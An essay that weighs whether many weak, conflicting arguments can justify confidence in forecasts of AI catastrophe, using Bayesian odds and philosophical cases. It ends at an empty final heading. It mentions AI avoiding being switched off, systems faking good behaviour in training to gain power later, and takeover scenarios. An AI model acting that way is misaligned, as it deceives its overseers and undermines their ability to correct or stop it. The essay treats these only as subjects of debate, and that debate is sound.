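# Can many weak and conflicting arguments justify confidence in a forecast of catastrophe?

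## The dispute over arguments that share only a conclusion

Some AI researchers, philosophers and writers expect that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but their reasons differ. Some fear that a system trained with present methods will acquire goals nobody intended and pursue them against human resistance. Others worry more about competition among many systems, and a few who share the conclusion reject one another's premises. A scattered case is a set of arguments that support one conclusion but share no agreed structure and may rest on conflicting premises. The question of how much confidence such a case can justify also arises for older scientific theories and warnings, but people have argued it most fully over AI.

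Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and critics tell them that their company's work will destroy the world. They open *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by complaining that they want to engage with these critics, but "there is no standard argument to respond to", and no single text unifies the people who hold the view. They did find a central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before today's language models existed. They chose to respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had just published with his colleague Nate Soares, because they thought it came closer than anything else to a canonical case.

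Barnett, one of the three, had met this difficulty before. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), he asked effective altruists (EAs, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) for the best article arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century exceeds 10%, so that he could reply to it. He had considered a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but Carlsmith had at first put the risk at only 5% before 2070, which seemed too low to represent people worried about AI. Carlsmith later raised the figure, and Barnett could not tell whether Carlsmith had met new arguments or become more convinced by the old ones. Respondents told Barnett that no single article would do. In the end he leaned towards replying to two articles, one on why AI takeover is likely unless people take specific countermeasures, and one on systems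 that fake good behaviour in training in order to gain power later.

So far, this is a complaint about how much work rebuttal takes. A critic who refutes the book has refuted one argument, and the next person to defend the conclusion may never have relied on it. That is frustrating, but it doesn't affect whether the conclusion is true.

By a second-hand account, Barnett and Erdil go further and take the variety of arguments for one conclusion as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people settled on the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards. Erdil contrasts this with economists, who give much the same few reasons why tariffs are generally bad, chiefly that countries gain by specialising in what they produce at the lowest relative cost and trading for the rest. The essay itself contains neither this claim nor the comparison with economists. SE Gyges, another critic of the doom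 case, makes a similar claim in *Against doom and pause AI*, writing that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument.

Tariffs are a convenient example because economists learn the same models, so their agreement on reasons partly reflects common training, and because they have a lot of data on trade. Nobody has comparable data on machines more capable than people. A conclusion can also be well established even if some of its supporters give poor reasons for it.

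Another reply is that a young field may see a danger before it agrees on the mechanism. AI research offers a partial precedent. Among the people who expected human-level AI fairly soon, some thought it would come from programs that learned by playing games, some from a new programming language for a self-improving "seed" program, and some from larger neural networks. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2009 that it would arrive around the present time, but he did not foresee that it would come from greatly enlarging a type of neural network called the transformer. These forecasters disagreed about the route but were confident for the same reason, since they all believed that computing power was growing and that intelligence is a kind of computation.

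This precedent establishes less than it might seem to. Legg is memorable because his forecast looks good now, while people who made equally confident forecasts about other technologies and were wrong are easier to forget. This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases or arguments people encounter are not a fair sample of those that exist. The precedent also depends on the common reason, which anyone could check by watching computers get faster. The young-field reply is therefore strongest where the conflicting arguments share a premise. The arguments about AI may share one, roughly that people will build very capable systems with goals of their own and that those goals will differ from human ones, but the part about goals is much harder to check than the growth of computing power. Someone could consistently accept the reply and still be wary of very high probabilities of doom.

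### The sceptics' reasons differ too

The sceptics also reach their shared conclusion for different reasons, so if variety of reasons were a sign of motivated reasoning, it would count against them too. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Barnett expects that AI systems with goals unlike ours will mostly work within existing institutions, seeking legal rights, selling their labour and trading with people, because trade benefits them more than revolt. He adds that GPT-4's decent behaviour is some evidence that good values carry over to new situations, and that societies tend to regulate technologies too much rather than too little. Gyges thinks instead that AI is a roughly normal science with roughly normal dangers, and that modern systems need so much electricity and hardware that none could improve itself explosively in a basement. Gyges concedes that this last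 point is shaky, since future algorithms might need far less energy.

Some of these grounds conflict. Other optimists rely on people keeping control, but Barnett does not; in 2023 he thought a benign takeover by AI was very likely even if alignment succeeded. Barnett and Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, also seem to disagree about timing. Barnett wrote in 2023 that a dramatic transformation of the world within ten years was pretty plausible, while Erdil, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that remote work would be fully automated around 2045. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists further grounds for doubt, including that market prices show no sign that investors expect superhuman AI soon and that predictions of enormous change usually fail.

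The two sides are not fully symmetric, though, because someone who predicts a catastrophe through a series of steps needs every step to hold, while someone who doubts it needs only one to fail. Ten doubters may each point to a different step without contradicting one another. Sceptics with different reasons can also appeal to a shared premise, much as the early forecasters of AI could. Barnett and colleagues observe that cars, planes and electricity became safer through repeated testing and repair, and they see no reason why AI should allow only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that repairs must be made before a system is strong enough to resist them, when nobody can yet fully test them against a system of that strength. Whether the record of earlier technologies applies to AI depends on how gradually systems reach that strength.

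### How premises combine

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion drawn from them. Evidence for a claim is a fact that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A bad argument has false premises or gives its conclusion no support, while a weak argument gives its conclusion a little support.

In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner sorts the arguments for catastrophe in nearly these terms, though he judges them largely by form. He calls an argument bad if it makes a long list of claims, most without evidence and some obviously wrong. His example of a weak argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most intellectual work) will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom us all. He thinks a good argument fits into a sentence or two, and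 each of its claims is self-evident or backed by evidence. He limits the length because every added detail is another chance to be wrong.

A commenter objected that many sentences in a long argument do not support the conclusion but only explain a term or clarify which of several similar arguments the speaker means. Another replied that shortening an argument does not help either, because a premise the conclusion needs can be false even if nobody states it. Both seem right, so length is a poor test of an argument's reliability. It is more useful to ask what happens to the conclusion when one premise fails.

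In a conjunctive case, the conclusion depends on every step holding. If there are five steps, each with an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In a disjunctive case, any one of several routes is enough. If there are three independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the three routes always occur together or not at all, the chance is only 20%.

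A third commenter on Zoellner's post offered three routes of the second kind, none of which requires an AI to want anything: a person uses a narrow AI tool to design a virus, a system that runs the whole world makes a catastrophic error, or an AI arms race leads to a world war. Refuting one does not refute the others. Actual cases usually mix the two forms, because each route is itself a chain of steps.

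### Odds and likelihood ratios

Premises can also support a conclusion separately by serving as clues. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at a neighbour's house, that there is a 20% chance the neighbour has gone on holiday. This is the prior, the probability given to a claim before the evidence in question is counted. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

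At noon the curtains are closed. Suppose that this happens on 60% of days when the neighbour is away and on 20% of days when the neighbour is at home. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false: 60 ÷ 20, or 3. The rule for changing one's mind, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds, is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

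The new odds are 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, here 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. If the street is also quiet, but is just as quiet when the neighbour is at home, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, as they would after a bad argument. Uncollected post with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 69%. But this second multiplication is legitimate only if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the neighbour is away, learning one clue doesn't change the probability of the other. Closed curtains at a second window would fail that condition, because whoever closed one pair probably closed both.

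The same calculation can include arguments. The evidence is that an argument of a certain quality exists, and the likelihood ratio depends on how surprising that would be if the conclusion were false. Nobody can count how often false conclusions have arguments that good, as one can count closed curtains, so the figures people give are judgements.

Zoellner started from 13%, the figure from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. He counted all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence, which is a likelihood ratio of 2, because he thought most of them rephrased the same point. He wrote that this raised the probability to 30%, but the correct figure is 23%, because the odds double from 0.15 to 0.30, and odds of 0.30 are a probability of 23%. Perhaps he read the odds as a percentage. He knew that even one bit was generous, since it assumes that no one betting in the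 market had ever heard that AGI might be dangerous. If they had, the 13% already included the weak arguments and he was counting them twice.

The slip matters less than the starting point. One commenter agreed with Zoellner that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but found the arguments for survival equally flawed, and so started near 50%. The same ratio of 2 then gives 67%. Two people can agree completely about the strength of the arguments and end up 44 percentage points apart. Nor is 50% obviously the neutral starting point, because someone who first divides the future into several outcomes, only one of them catastrophic, and gives each the same probability will start lower.

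"Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom" asks Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about AI systems that are earlier and weaker than superintelligence. It does not demand that they produce a hostile superintelligence. Its complaint is that their theory accommodates whatever the weaker systems do. If that is right, and the theory makes friendly chatbots exactly as probable as its rivals do, then the friendliness of chatbots has a likelihood ratio of 1. It gives no reason to believe the theory, but it does not lower the theory's probability either.

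Yet Barnett and colleagues also hold that ordinary experience with AI counts against the theory, because the theory would most naturally predict systems that plot against people, and users rarely if ever catch them doing so. This means the likelihood ratio is below 1. The two charges cannot both be fully true of the same version of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly talk is poor evidence about a system's motives, since developers train the system until it talks that way. Put this way, the two sides disagree about one likelihood ratio, which is easier to resolve than whether the theory resembles theology, another of the essay's charges.

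### Truth, support and justification

Much of the dispute about scattered cases fails to separate three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether the arguments support it, and whether a particular person is justified in believing it. Suppose the neighbour is away, and a friend believes this because of a horoscope. The belief is true, but the argument for it is bad and the friend is not justified. Someone who saw the closed curtains and uncollected post would have decent support for the same belief, though it would be false if the neighbour were ill in bed. A third person, who saw none of this but was told by a reliable postman that the neighbour was away, can be justified without being able to give any argument about curtains.

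People in the AI dispute do hold such mixed positions. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that the arguments on both sides are bad but that the doom conclusion is probably true. It bases this on a further argument, that building something more intelligent than all of humanity already means giving up control over what happens. A reader may find this argument no better than the others, but the position is coherent, because showing that an argument fails removes a reason to believe its conclusion without giving a reason to reject it.

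The suspicion of motivated reasoning concerns the third question. If it is correct, some believers hold their view for reasons that have little to do with AI, and their confidence deserves less weight as testimony, but their premises could still be true. Barnett and colleagues' complaint about missing evidence concerns the second question, and it would stand even if everyone who expects catastrophe were sincere. Using either complaint to answer the first question requires a prior and an estimate of how likely such arguments and believers would be to appear if the danger were real and if it were not.

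## A dozen bad arguments for something true

If you asked a dozen people in the street why they believe the Earth is round, you could get a dozen bad arguments for something true. One might say that Columbus proved it, although he never sailed round the world. Another might say that water drains from a sink in opposite directions on either side of the equator, which is false, because the shape of the sink matters far more. A third might say that the other planets are round, which wouldn't settle the shape of this one. They might all forget better evidence, such as photographs from space. You could also get a dozen bad arguments for evolution, which is true as well. Some people would wrongly say that giraffes got long necks by stretching, and others that humans descend from chimpanzees.

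People who expect an AI catastrophe could put this thought experiment to a critic who finds all their arguments poor. Their reply would go like this:

- Every argument that the dozen people gave for a round Earth is bad.
- The Earth is round.
- So a claim can be true even if every argument someone has heard for it is bad.
- Every argument the critic has heard for an AI catastrophe is bad.
- So the catastrophe may still be coming.

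The reasoning is sound, but "may" means only that the critic hasn't ruled the catastrophe out. A dozen members of a flat-Earth society would also give a dozen bad arguments. To get from "may" to "probably", someone would have to add that the AI forecast is credible for the same kinds of reasons as the round Earth, which none of the dozen people said. The questioner already knew the Earth was round from satellites and surveying, whereas nobody already knows whether the AI forecast is true.

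A commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* made nearly the same point. The commenter wrote that most arguments for almost anything are bad or weak, whether or not the conclusion is true, so bad arguments for a conclusion are not strong evidence against it. The commenter added that one sufficiently strong argument can outweigh all the bad ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the bad arguments as a refutation, but it doesn't support a conclusion that has only bad arguments behind it.

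### When a refutation reaches the conclusion

Inferring that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad is a fallacy. Refuting the argument should only remove the confidence it added. Suppose a woman gives a claim a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 0.11. She then hears an argument to which she assigns a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds to 0.44 and her probability to 31%. If she later learns that the argument depended on a misread graph, she should return to 10%, but she has no reason to go lower.

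Disproving a premise also disproves the conclusion if the conclusion can't be true without that premise. For example, a proof that no machine could ever outperform people at planning would rule out a machine that outplans humanity. Showing that evolution is a poor guide to how AI systems learn would weaken the forecast much less, because a person could expect the same catastrophe without relying on evolution. It also matters whether a critic has shown that a premise is false or only that nobody has supported it. Much criticism of the AI forecasts is of the second kind, which by itself returns people to their priors.

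Sometimes a listener can't tell a good argument from a bad one. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a Slate Star Codex essay, gives the rule that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence, and the listener should keep their prior. The essayist applies this mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reason. By the same logic, if true claims attract arguments as bad as those for false ones, a bad argument is no evidence against the claim. That is probably about right for casual answers from people in the street. It would be less plausible after a long search by specialists, who might be expected to find a better argument if the claim were true.

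### What the dozen people are relying on

Few would call the dozen people irrational for believing the Earth is round, so something other than their arguments must justify their belief. In his *Preface to Saint Joan* (1924), however, Bernard Shaw argued that not one person in a hundred could give the physical reasons for the belief, and that modern people were simply credulous about anything scientific.

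In *The Flat Earth theory*, Orwell (1946) thought Shaw was exaggerating but had a point. He tested his own reasons for believing the Earth is round against an imaginary opponent who holds that it is egg-shaped. A ship's mast stays visible after its hull has disappeared below the horizon, which proves that the sea curves but not that the Earth is a sphere. The sun and moon look round, but they might be flat discs, and the Earth need not resemble them. The Earth casts a round shadow on the moon during an eclipse, but Orwell knew only from newspapers and science booklets that the shadow was the Earth's.

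So he appealed to the Astronomer Royal, and when his opponent asked how he could test an astronomer, he answered that astronomers correctly predict eclipses. He then undermined this answer by recalling that the ancient Egyptians, as he believed, had also predicted eclipses while thinking that the sun went round the Earth. His last argument was that navigators who assume a spherical Earth arrive where they mean to. He called his reasons "rather precarious" and concluded that most knowledge rests on authority.

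Orwell knew his arguments about masts and shadows were partial, but his test of the experts is better than he made it sound. Although he couldn't follow the astronomy, he could see whether an eclipse came on the predicted day. The Egyptian objection shows only that a successful forecast supports the particular beliefs used to make it. Ancient astronomers could forecast eclipses from cycles in old records, without any view about the shape of the Earth. Successful navigation does support a round Earth, because navigators' calculations use its shape.

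Philosophers disagree about whether Orwell needed to test anyone. David Hume held that people should believe a witness because experience shows that witnesses of that sort are usually right. Thomas Reid thought that people may trust what others tell them unless they have some reason for doubt. On Reid's view, Orwell could have stopped at the Astronomer Royal. The speaker's own reasons may not matter much. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist schoolteacher who disbelieves in evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Lackey argues that the pupils can come to know things about evolution that their teacher doesn't believe. One of the dozen people in the street could likewise pass on a well-supported statement along with a terrible argument for it.

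Some people who give bad arguments for something true may once have had good evidence and forgotten it. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science pages of the *New York Times*. She still believes it but can't remember where she learned it. Goldman thinks her belief remains justified. Philosophers who think justification must come from what a person currently has in mind may answer that Sally's general trust in her memory is enough. Goldman also gives a variant in which Sally read the story in an unreliable tabloid. She has the same belief, confidence and trust in her memory, but her belief seems unjustified. If Goldman is right, questioning a person isn't enough to determine whether a belief like this is justified.

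In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman observed that people rarely keep track of their reasons and would clutter their minds if they tried. He argued that they should therefore give up a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they can no longer recall any. So a man who really believes the Earth is round because of Columbus should reconsider when he learns the history. If he learned at school that the Earth is round, and mentioned Columbus only because someone stopped him in the street and asked, he can admit he was wrong about Columbus and keep his belief.

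People can also perceive something correctly and explain it badly. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire commander who led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to water as expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The commander ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. That is a bad argument for leaving a building, but his judgement was good because he had learned from many fires how they normally behave. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and people have had the chance to learn them. Nobody has dealt with a machine more capable than people, so it is hard to credit anyone with expert intuition about such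 machines.

These cases all depend on the difference between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. Keith Lehrer tested this difference in 1971 with a story about a lawyer who believes in tarot cards. The lawyer reads the cards as showing that his client is innocent, which prompts him to re-examine the evidence. He finds a complicated but sound line of reasoning that clears the client, but admits that only the cards convince him. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows that his client is innocent. Many other philosophers think he doesn't know it, because his belief isn't based on the good reasons he has.

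When someone in the AI dispute loses one argument for catastrophe and calmly produces another, that alone doesn't show motivated reasoning, though it can look as though nothing would change their mind. The first argument may never have been the basis of their belief. Someone with excellent grounds for believing the Earth is round would react the same way after losing the argument about Columbus, and so would someone with no grounds at all. Telling them apart requires finding out what the belief rests on.

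### Where the good evidence might be

The round Earth is an easy case because good evidence exists and anyone can find it. Suppose instead that all the satellites, instruments and records were destroyed long ago and only the belief survived. The people in the street would say the same things, and their belief would still come from good evidence, but nobody could check that it did. Or suppose that before telescopes existed, when nobody had any evidence, someone claimed that other planets had moons and gave a muddled philosophical argument for it. The claim is true, and the muddled argument is no reason to reject it, but the believer was right by luck.

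A forecast of AI catastrophe is most like the ordinary belief that the Earth is round if specialists have the evidence and everyone else defers to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for this. In a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that is much weaker than forecasting a catastrophe, because someone could agree while putting the risk at 1%. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The idea is central to many of the arguments for catastrophe, so most of the experts' concern probably rests on something else. They may have learned something relevant from building the systems, or they may have little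 more evidence than non-specialists do.

The survey also found that experts tended towards one of two views, seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. Even Reid would count a split like that as a reason for doubt, so an outsider still faces Orwell's question of how to test an expert. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked every year, and some forecasters have done well. But their success is poor evidence that they can predict what goals very capable systems would have, because they could have projected rising capability from past trends alone, much as ancient astronomers could forecast eclipses by counting.

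Two commenters on Zoellner's post argued about this kind of deference. One wrote that AI stood out from other possible worries because many people the commenter considered smart gave a high probability of doom. The other thought this was an awful reason and told the first to leave the discussion to people with independently informed opinions. That response would be fair if the first commenter expected to count as an independent voice for the conclusion, but it seems too harsh if they only wanted to decide how worried to be, because people decide most things by deferring to others.

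Lost evidence fits the AI case less well, but it does apply to some people. Another commenter told Zoellner that people sometimes form a prior through exposure to arguments that don't fully capture it. A researcher might spend years working through particular designs and failures, forget most of them, and keep a sense that the problem is hard. Goldman would accept that this belief could be justified. But when a commenter reported a great deal of thought and study, Zoellner replied that if people had a different starting point because of long thought that nobody could explain to him, he would add that to his list of bad arguments.

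This is a reasonable rule for what should persuade Zoellner, since he can't tell whether the forgotten thinking was careful or careless. But the commenter's own belief may still have been justified. Claims of lost evidence are also easier to check in the AI debate than in the story of the destroyed records, because much of the debate took place in writing that survives. Someone who rereads the old arguments and finds them poor has some reason to trust the earlier confidence less. If the arguments turn out to be good, the reader still shouldn't count them twice, once in the prior and once on rereading.

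The case for saying that nobody has ever had the evidence is that no species has built anything more intelligent than itself. One of Zoellner's commenters compared the dispute to an argument, held before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, about whether people would survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Both sides could have found decent arguments and kept going indefinitely. In fact, drivers often survive and sometimes die, depending on the boat and the driver, and the two sides could have learned more only from details that nobody had yet.

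If there is no evidence for the risk, something else must explain why so many people believe in it. *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* lists several possible explanations, including that people discuss the risk mostly online, where negative views do well, and that fear of powerful AI may help AI companies attract investment. The essay concedes that these explanations are flawed. They could explain why people would believe in an imaginary danger, but the same pressures would exist if the danger were real.

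An event can be unprecedented and still leave evidence in advance. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody had measured the crucial reaction, between nitrogen nuclei, so they assumed pessimistic values for it. They found that the air would still lose energy by radiation, which they understood well, faster than it gained energy. In the AI forecast, the growth in capability also rests on something people have measured or can at least set limits on. Claims about what a system far more capable than people would pursue mostly don't, except by extension from weaker systems, and the two sides disagree about whether that extension is legitimate. This part of the forecast seems closer to the moons before telescopes than to the round Earth, and most stories of AI takeover depend on it.

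### A better argument, or another one

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* holds that the arguments are bad and the conclusion is probably true, which is the position the thought experiment allows. Its verdict on the sceptics is hasty, though. As a representative sample of their arguments, it offers a paper called "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which a reader identified as an April Fools' joke. The essayist agreed and suggested a serious talk instead, adding that none of the talk's counterarguments mattered to the essay's main case.

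That case starts from a definition. The essayist traces "intelligence" to Latin words for choosing between things, and takes it to mean whatever allows someone to choose what happens despite opposition. If people build something with more intelligence in this sense than all humans together, it decides what happens, and the argument needs no further steps. The conclusion follows only because the definition contains it. A company might build a system that beats everyone at mathematics, programming and chess and still find that people can overrule it. The essayist also departs from the definition by remarking that the smartest people probably aren't in charge today, since the definition makes whoever gets their way the smartest.

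The essay's second argument, which does not depend on the definition, is that an AI would need only a slight but consistent advantage over people. The essay illustrates this with a video game in which players have ratings from 0 to about 14,000. Suppose that each 1,500 points a player gains triples the team's odds of winning. A top player who joins an otherwise even match among players rated 2,000 is eight such steps above the rest, so the odds that the top player's team wins are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1. But eight steps is an enormous advantage, so the example doesn't show what a slight one can do.

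Repeated contests would better show how a small advantage can matter. A player who wins 51% of contests will win the majority of 10,001 independent contests about 98% of the time. This is a reason to worry about systems that are only a little better than people, if the contests are independent, the results add up, and people can't change the rules once they notice they are losing. Humans might lose to AI at trade and persuasion for years and still control the electricity supply. But they might have handed that over too, since the essayist expects any rational designer to prefer the more reliable machine for every task.

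All of this concerns who has control, and the step from losing control to dying needs a claim about the machine's goals. The essayist says that "human flourishing" is an impossibly small target among possible goals. Yet the essayist begins by rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training gives systems unpredictable goals, on the ground that developers get what they optimise for. The essayist even says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, basically works. The two claims are compatible if human flourishing is hard to define, but the essayist doesn't argue that it is. Without that argument, a reader who accepts the opening has little reason to think that developers would miss the target.

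The essay's argument for loss of control is better than most, at least if someone builds a machine with a lasting advantage over every human group. Its argument for extinction has a gap in roughly the same place where critics find gaps in the others. The essayist also exempts language models from the warning, calling them not particularly dangerous, so little that anyone could observe in today's systems would count for or against the warning.

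## When weak arguments add up and when they repeat one another

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Charles Sanders Peirce criticised Descartes for replacing the many-sided arguments of the Middle Ages with a single thread of inference, which often depended on premises that were easy to overlook. Peirce wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences, which in his view trusted the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He thought reasoning should be like a cable rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. A cable can hold even if its fibres are very thin, as long as they are "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected".

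Peirce didn't explain there what connects the fibres, but an example later in the essay suggests an answer. Someone finds a text in cipher with fewer than 26 different characters. One character makes up about 11% of the text, and three others make up about 8.5%, 8% and 7.5%. In English, e, t, a and s have roughly these frequencies. Each match is poor evidence by itself, because several other letters are nearly as common. But if the reader substitutes those four letters and can then find letters for all the other characters that make the text sensible English, the solution is very probably right. Each guess is a check on the others, since one wrong letter would spoil every word it appears in. Susan Haack, in *From the Chain to the Cable*, traces Peirce's theory of inquiry through metaphors like the cable, and elsewhere she uses a crossword to make a similar point. A solver trusts an entry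 because it fits both its clue and the entries that cross it.

Most scattered cases have little of this, because their arguments share no structure that would let us use one to check another. If the arguments add up at all, they do so as separate clues.

### Leaky buckets

Antony Flew, then a well-known atheist philosopher, thought that failed proofs of God still fail when collected together. If one leaky bucket won't hold water, he wrote in *God and Philosophy* (1966), there is no reason to think ten will. Richard Swinburne replied in *The Existence of God* (2004) that ten leaky buckets can hold water if someone jams them together so that the solid parts of each cover the holes in the next.

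Swinburne more usefully distinguishes two kinds of argument. A P-inductive argument makes its conclusion more probable than not. For example, if 70% of the people in the Bogside, a district of Derry, are Catholic, and Doherty lives there, then Doherty is probably Catholic. A C-inductive argument only makes its conclusion more probable than it was before. If observers in different parts of the world have seen 100 ravens and all were black, their observations give some reason to think that all ravens at all times are black. They don't make that conclusion probable, because ravens long ago may have been a different colour.

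In terms of odds, a C-inductive argument has a likelihood ratio above 1. Whether it is also P-inductive depends on the prior as well as the ratio. An argument can fail as a proof and still be C-inductive, so we can't tell from the failure of ten proofs how strongly they support the conclusion together. Flew was right about bad arguments, which have a ratio of 1, and Swinburne was right about weak ones. In any particular dispute, we still have to find out whether the arguments are bad or weak.

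Swinburne also asks for premises that both sides know to be true. An argument that God exists because life is meaningful, and life is meaningful only if God exists, is valid, but an atheist will reject one of the premises. Likewise, an argument that starts from the premise that advanced AI will have goals opposed to ours may be sound, but it gives a sceptic who doubts that premise no reason to change their mind. Adding five more arguments with the same premise won't help.

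Some arguments that seem to add up are really links in a chain, which fails if any one of them fails. Stephen Law's *A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God?* describes a prosecutor who has fibres from Jones's clothes at a murder scene, an eyewitness and a confession to a cellmate. If the defence shows that the confession was fake, the rest may still be enough to convict Jones. Law then imagines a prosecutor who argues that somebody killed the victim, that the killer was human, had two legs, spoke English and wore clothes, and that the killer was a man called McLatchie. Five of the six arguments are excellent, but the prosecutor is still far from a conviction because the evidence about legs and clothes fits almost every other suspect equally well.

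It is fairly easy to make a good case that AI will be powerful, that companies will use it widely and that nobody fully understands how it works. But people who expect a benign future often accept all three claims. If the predicted catastrophe depends on the systems' goals, strong arguments for these claims can't make up for a poor argument about those goals.

### Counting everything once

*Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, by the philosophy blogger exapologist, illustrates Swinburne's method with another murder. Either Smith or Jones did it, and both men's fingerprints are on the gun. Smith had a strong grudge against the victim and lived five minutes away. Jones only disliked the victim, lived an hour away and is a terrible shot. A somewhat reliable acquaintance says that Jones was at home ten minutes before the murder. Together the clues make Smith's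 guilt probable, though none of them does so alone.

Someone who mentioned only Jones's fingerprints and his dislike of the victim could make him look guilty instead. exapologist thinks that defenders of theism do something like this when they add up fine-tuning, consciousness and religious experience but leave out pointless suffering and religious disagreement. Even if the favourable evidence alone raised the probability to 90%, exapologist thinks, the rest would bring it back down to about 50%. (Swinburne does discuss suffering at length, but he thinks it counts for much less.)

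exapologist goes too far in concluding that cumulative arguments for God do no better than the same arguments taken singly. As a commenter pointed out, a collection that only brings the probability up to 50% may still have achieved a lot, if any one of its arguments would have left it far lower. The demand to count everything is sound, though, and Peirce had made it too. He described a cholera patient whom a physician bled copiously and who was well the next morning. This is some evidence that bleeding helps, but it would be worth nothing if cholera patients often recovered suddenly and the physician had kept quiet about a hundred other trials.

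Evidence should not be counted twice. According to Internet Infidels' *An Analysis of Richard Swinburne's The Existence of God* (2010), a critical outline of the book, Swinburne arranges his arguments so that each one builds on those before it. This is the right procedure, because the likelihood ratio of a new argument should be calculated given the arguments already counted. For example, someone who has counted the fact that there is an orderly universe shouldn't then add the fact that there is a universe, since the first fact includes the second. The order of the arguments changes how much credit each one gets, but it shouldn't change the total.

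### Many weak arguments or one stronger one

In 2013 a mathematician described how he had changed his approach to questions without clear-cut evidence, such as whether philanthropists should pay for work on AI risk. He used to look for a single relatively strong argument on each question, which made his views unstable because a new fact could force him to rethink the whole argument. He noticed that new evidence supported some other people's views more often than his own, even though their arguments had seemed to him too weak to be worth mentioning. Eventually he decided that they were combining many weak and largely independent arguments, and that he should do the same.

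His main example was the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject at university raises people's earnings on average. He gave six arguments for it, each of which has an obvious answer:

- Graduates in quantitative subjects earn more than others. (They may have been more able to begin with.)
- Outside medicine, law and management, the best-known high-paying jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. (School mathematics may be enough for them.)
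- These subjects attract intelligent students, so the degree signals intelligence to employers. (Students can signal it in other ways, and a hard course may lower their grades.)
- Quantitative subjects give students clearer tests of whether they are right, which makes them more capable generally. (Earnings may depend more on social connections.)
- Conventional wisdom supports the claim. (It is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the first argument.)
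- His clever friends, who enjoy disputing conventional wisdom, had never disputed this. (Nobody can dispute everything.)

He then supposed that the counterarguments had a 50% chance of defeating each argument. If these chances are independent, the probability that all six arguments fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. He admitted that some of the counterarguments overlapped, and put his confidence in the claim at about 90%.

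The 1.6% is the probability that all the arguments fail, not the probability that the claim is false. If just one argument survives, it is still a weak argument. Likelihood ratios can be used to estimate the probability of the claim itself. Starting from 50%, six conditionally independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise it to 92%, so his figure is reasonable if the arguments are that strong and independent. But they don't look very independent. High pay in finance and software is part of why quantitative graduates earn more. Conventional wisdom probably reflects the same earnings, and the friends may have stayed quiet because they believed it too.

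Critics of the method also argued that the strongest few arguments usually provide most of the evidence. This is often right, since it takes eight independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5 to outweigh a single argument with a ratio of 20. They added that a list of points for and against hides how the points fit together. A doubt about a step that the conclusion needs may look like one small objection among many, although it could defeat the whole case. People can also easily find weak arguments for whatever they already want to believe. The mathematician accepted most of these criticisms and recommended using both methods together. He also suggested asking what the world would be like if a claim were true, making four to eight independent predictions, and only then checking them.

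He thought the most serious danger was that all the weak arguments could have a single cause. His example was an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues think well of it, the project itself looks sound, and impressive people are joining the field. A bubble would explain all four of these seemingly separate reasons to invest. It would make the sector grow, and the colleagues would have missed it, just as the investor has. Enthusiastic talk would have biased the investor's opinion of the project, and impressive people would be joining because everyone else was.

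### Twelve arguments

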